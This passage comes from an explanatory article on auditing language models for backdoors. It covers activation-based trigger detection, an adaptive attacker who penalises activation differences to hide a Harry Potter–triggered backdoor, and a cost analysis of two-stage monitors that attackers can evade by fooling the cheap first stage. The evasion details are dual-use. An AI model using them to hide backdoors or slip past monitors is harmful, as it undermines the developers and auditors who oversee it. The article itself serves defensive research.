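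In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The auditor had 518 groups of ten prompts. One group was about Harry Potter but didn't express the obsession, and its average difference was still six standard deviations above the benign average. An auditor could therefore learn what the trigger involves without guessing it exactly. When the prompts did contain the trigger, the differences for the eight backdoored models were between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the benign average.

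The method is less suited to finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because an arbitrary string has no related topics that an auditor might happen to try. It also needs a clean anchor model, access to the suspect model's activations and a new fine-tuning run for each suspect. The anchor doesn't have to be the exact model the suspect came from, but a less closely related one may differ from the suspect in ways unrelated to any trigger, such as how it refuses harmful requests.

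If contamination puts the trigger in the training prompts, the second model can learn the backdoor too, and the difference disappears. The paper acknowledges this risk. An attacker who knew which public collection of conversations auditors use might be able to add triggered prompts to it, although how many they would need is an open question.

The researchers tested an attacker who knows the method, using the Harry Potter backdoor. The attacker adds a penalty that keeps the suspect's activations close to the anchor's on chosen prompts that don't contain the trigger. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first. Here are the results when those prompts included both near misses and ordinary instructions:

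| Strength of the penalty | Triggers that activated the backdoor | Rank of the Harry Potter group out of 518 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

The paper concludes that hiding the backdoor also weakens it. But a backdoor that works half the time could still be useful to an attacker who can try several prompts, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it. The result also covers only one backdoor and one form of penalty, so a better attack might hide the backdoor while weakening it less.

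### Combining a cheap monitor with a costly check

Keenan and colleagues suggest using functional attribution as a second stage. An activation monitor that takes little compute would check every input with a low threshold for flagging, and functional attribution, which takes more compute, would check only the flagged inputs. Whether this helps depends on how much the two detectors' errors overlap.

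Suppose that a million inputs include 100 attacks. The monitor catches 80 attacks and flags 5% of normal inputs, while the check catches 90 and flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the check catches 90% of the attacks that the monitor misses, and it wrongly flags 1% of the normal inputs that the monitor wrongly flags. If their errors are fully correlated, the monitor misses every attack that the check misses, and it wrongly flags every normal input that the check wrongly flags. The table shows what happens if the developer raises an alarm when either detector flags an input, or only when both do:

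| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 80 | 49,995 |
| Check alone | 90 | 9,999 |
| Either, independent errors | 98 | 59,494 |
| Either, fully correlated errors | 90 | 49,995 |
| Both, independent errors | 72 | 500 |
| Both, fully correlated errors | 80 | 9,999 |

If an alarm from either detector counts, missed attacks fall from ten to two when the detectors' errors are independent. When the errors are fully correlated, the combination is no better than the check alone, and the developer has to deal with five times as many false alarms.

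The two-stage system flags an input only if both detectors flag it. Its main benefits are fewer false alarms and less computing. If the detectors' errors are independent, about 13% of the system's alarms are real, compared with 0.9% for the check alone. The check also has to examine only about 50,000 inputs, which at 26 seconds each would take about 15 chips instead of 300. However, the system catches fewer attacks than either detector alone, because an attack that the monitor misses never reaches the check. If the errors are fully correlated, the system still saves computing time, but it has as many false alarms as the check and catches fewer attacks.

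An attacker who knows about the two stages therefore only has to evade the first. For example, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.660 on the backdoor trained to evade it. If its scores for normal and triggered inputs followed two Gaussians with equal variance, the monitor would have to flag about 76% of normal inputs to send 90% of the attacks to the second stage, which would eliminate most of the savings in computation. Sending a random 1% of unflagged inputs to the second stage would give the developer some chance of noticing repeated attacks, but it would miss most single ones.

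There is little direct evidence on how much the errors overlap. Functional attribution looks more promising to combine with an activation monitor than a second activation-based detector does, because it caught backdoors that such detectors missed. However, Keenan and colleagues leave measuring the overlap to future work. In one encouraging auditing study, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how an update had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates, with a false positive rate of 2.2%, and found more when it also received results from a test of the model's behaviour that takes little compute.

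Two detectors that make independent errors in tests may not do so in use. An attacker can search for inputs that both miss. Contaminated data can also make their errors overlap, because a developer will probably fit both detectors to the same trusted examples. If those examples include an attack, the monitor may stop flagging it, and then it will never reach the check.
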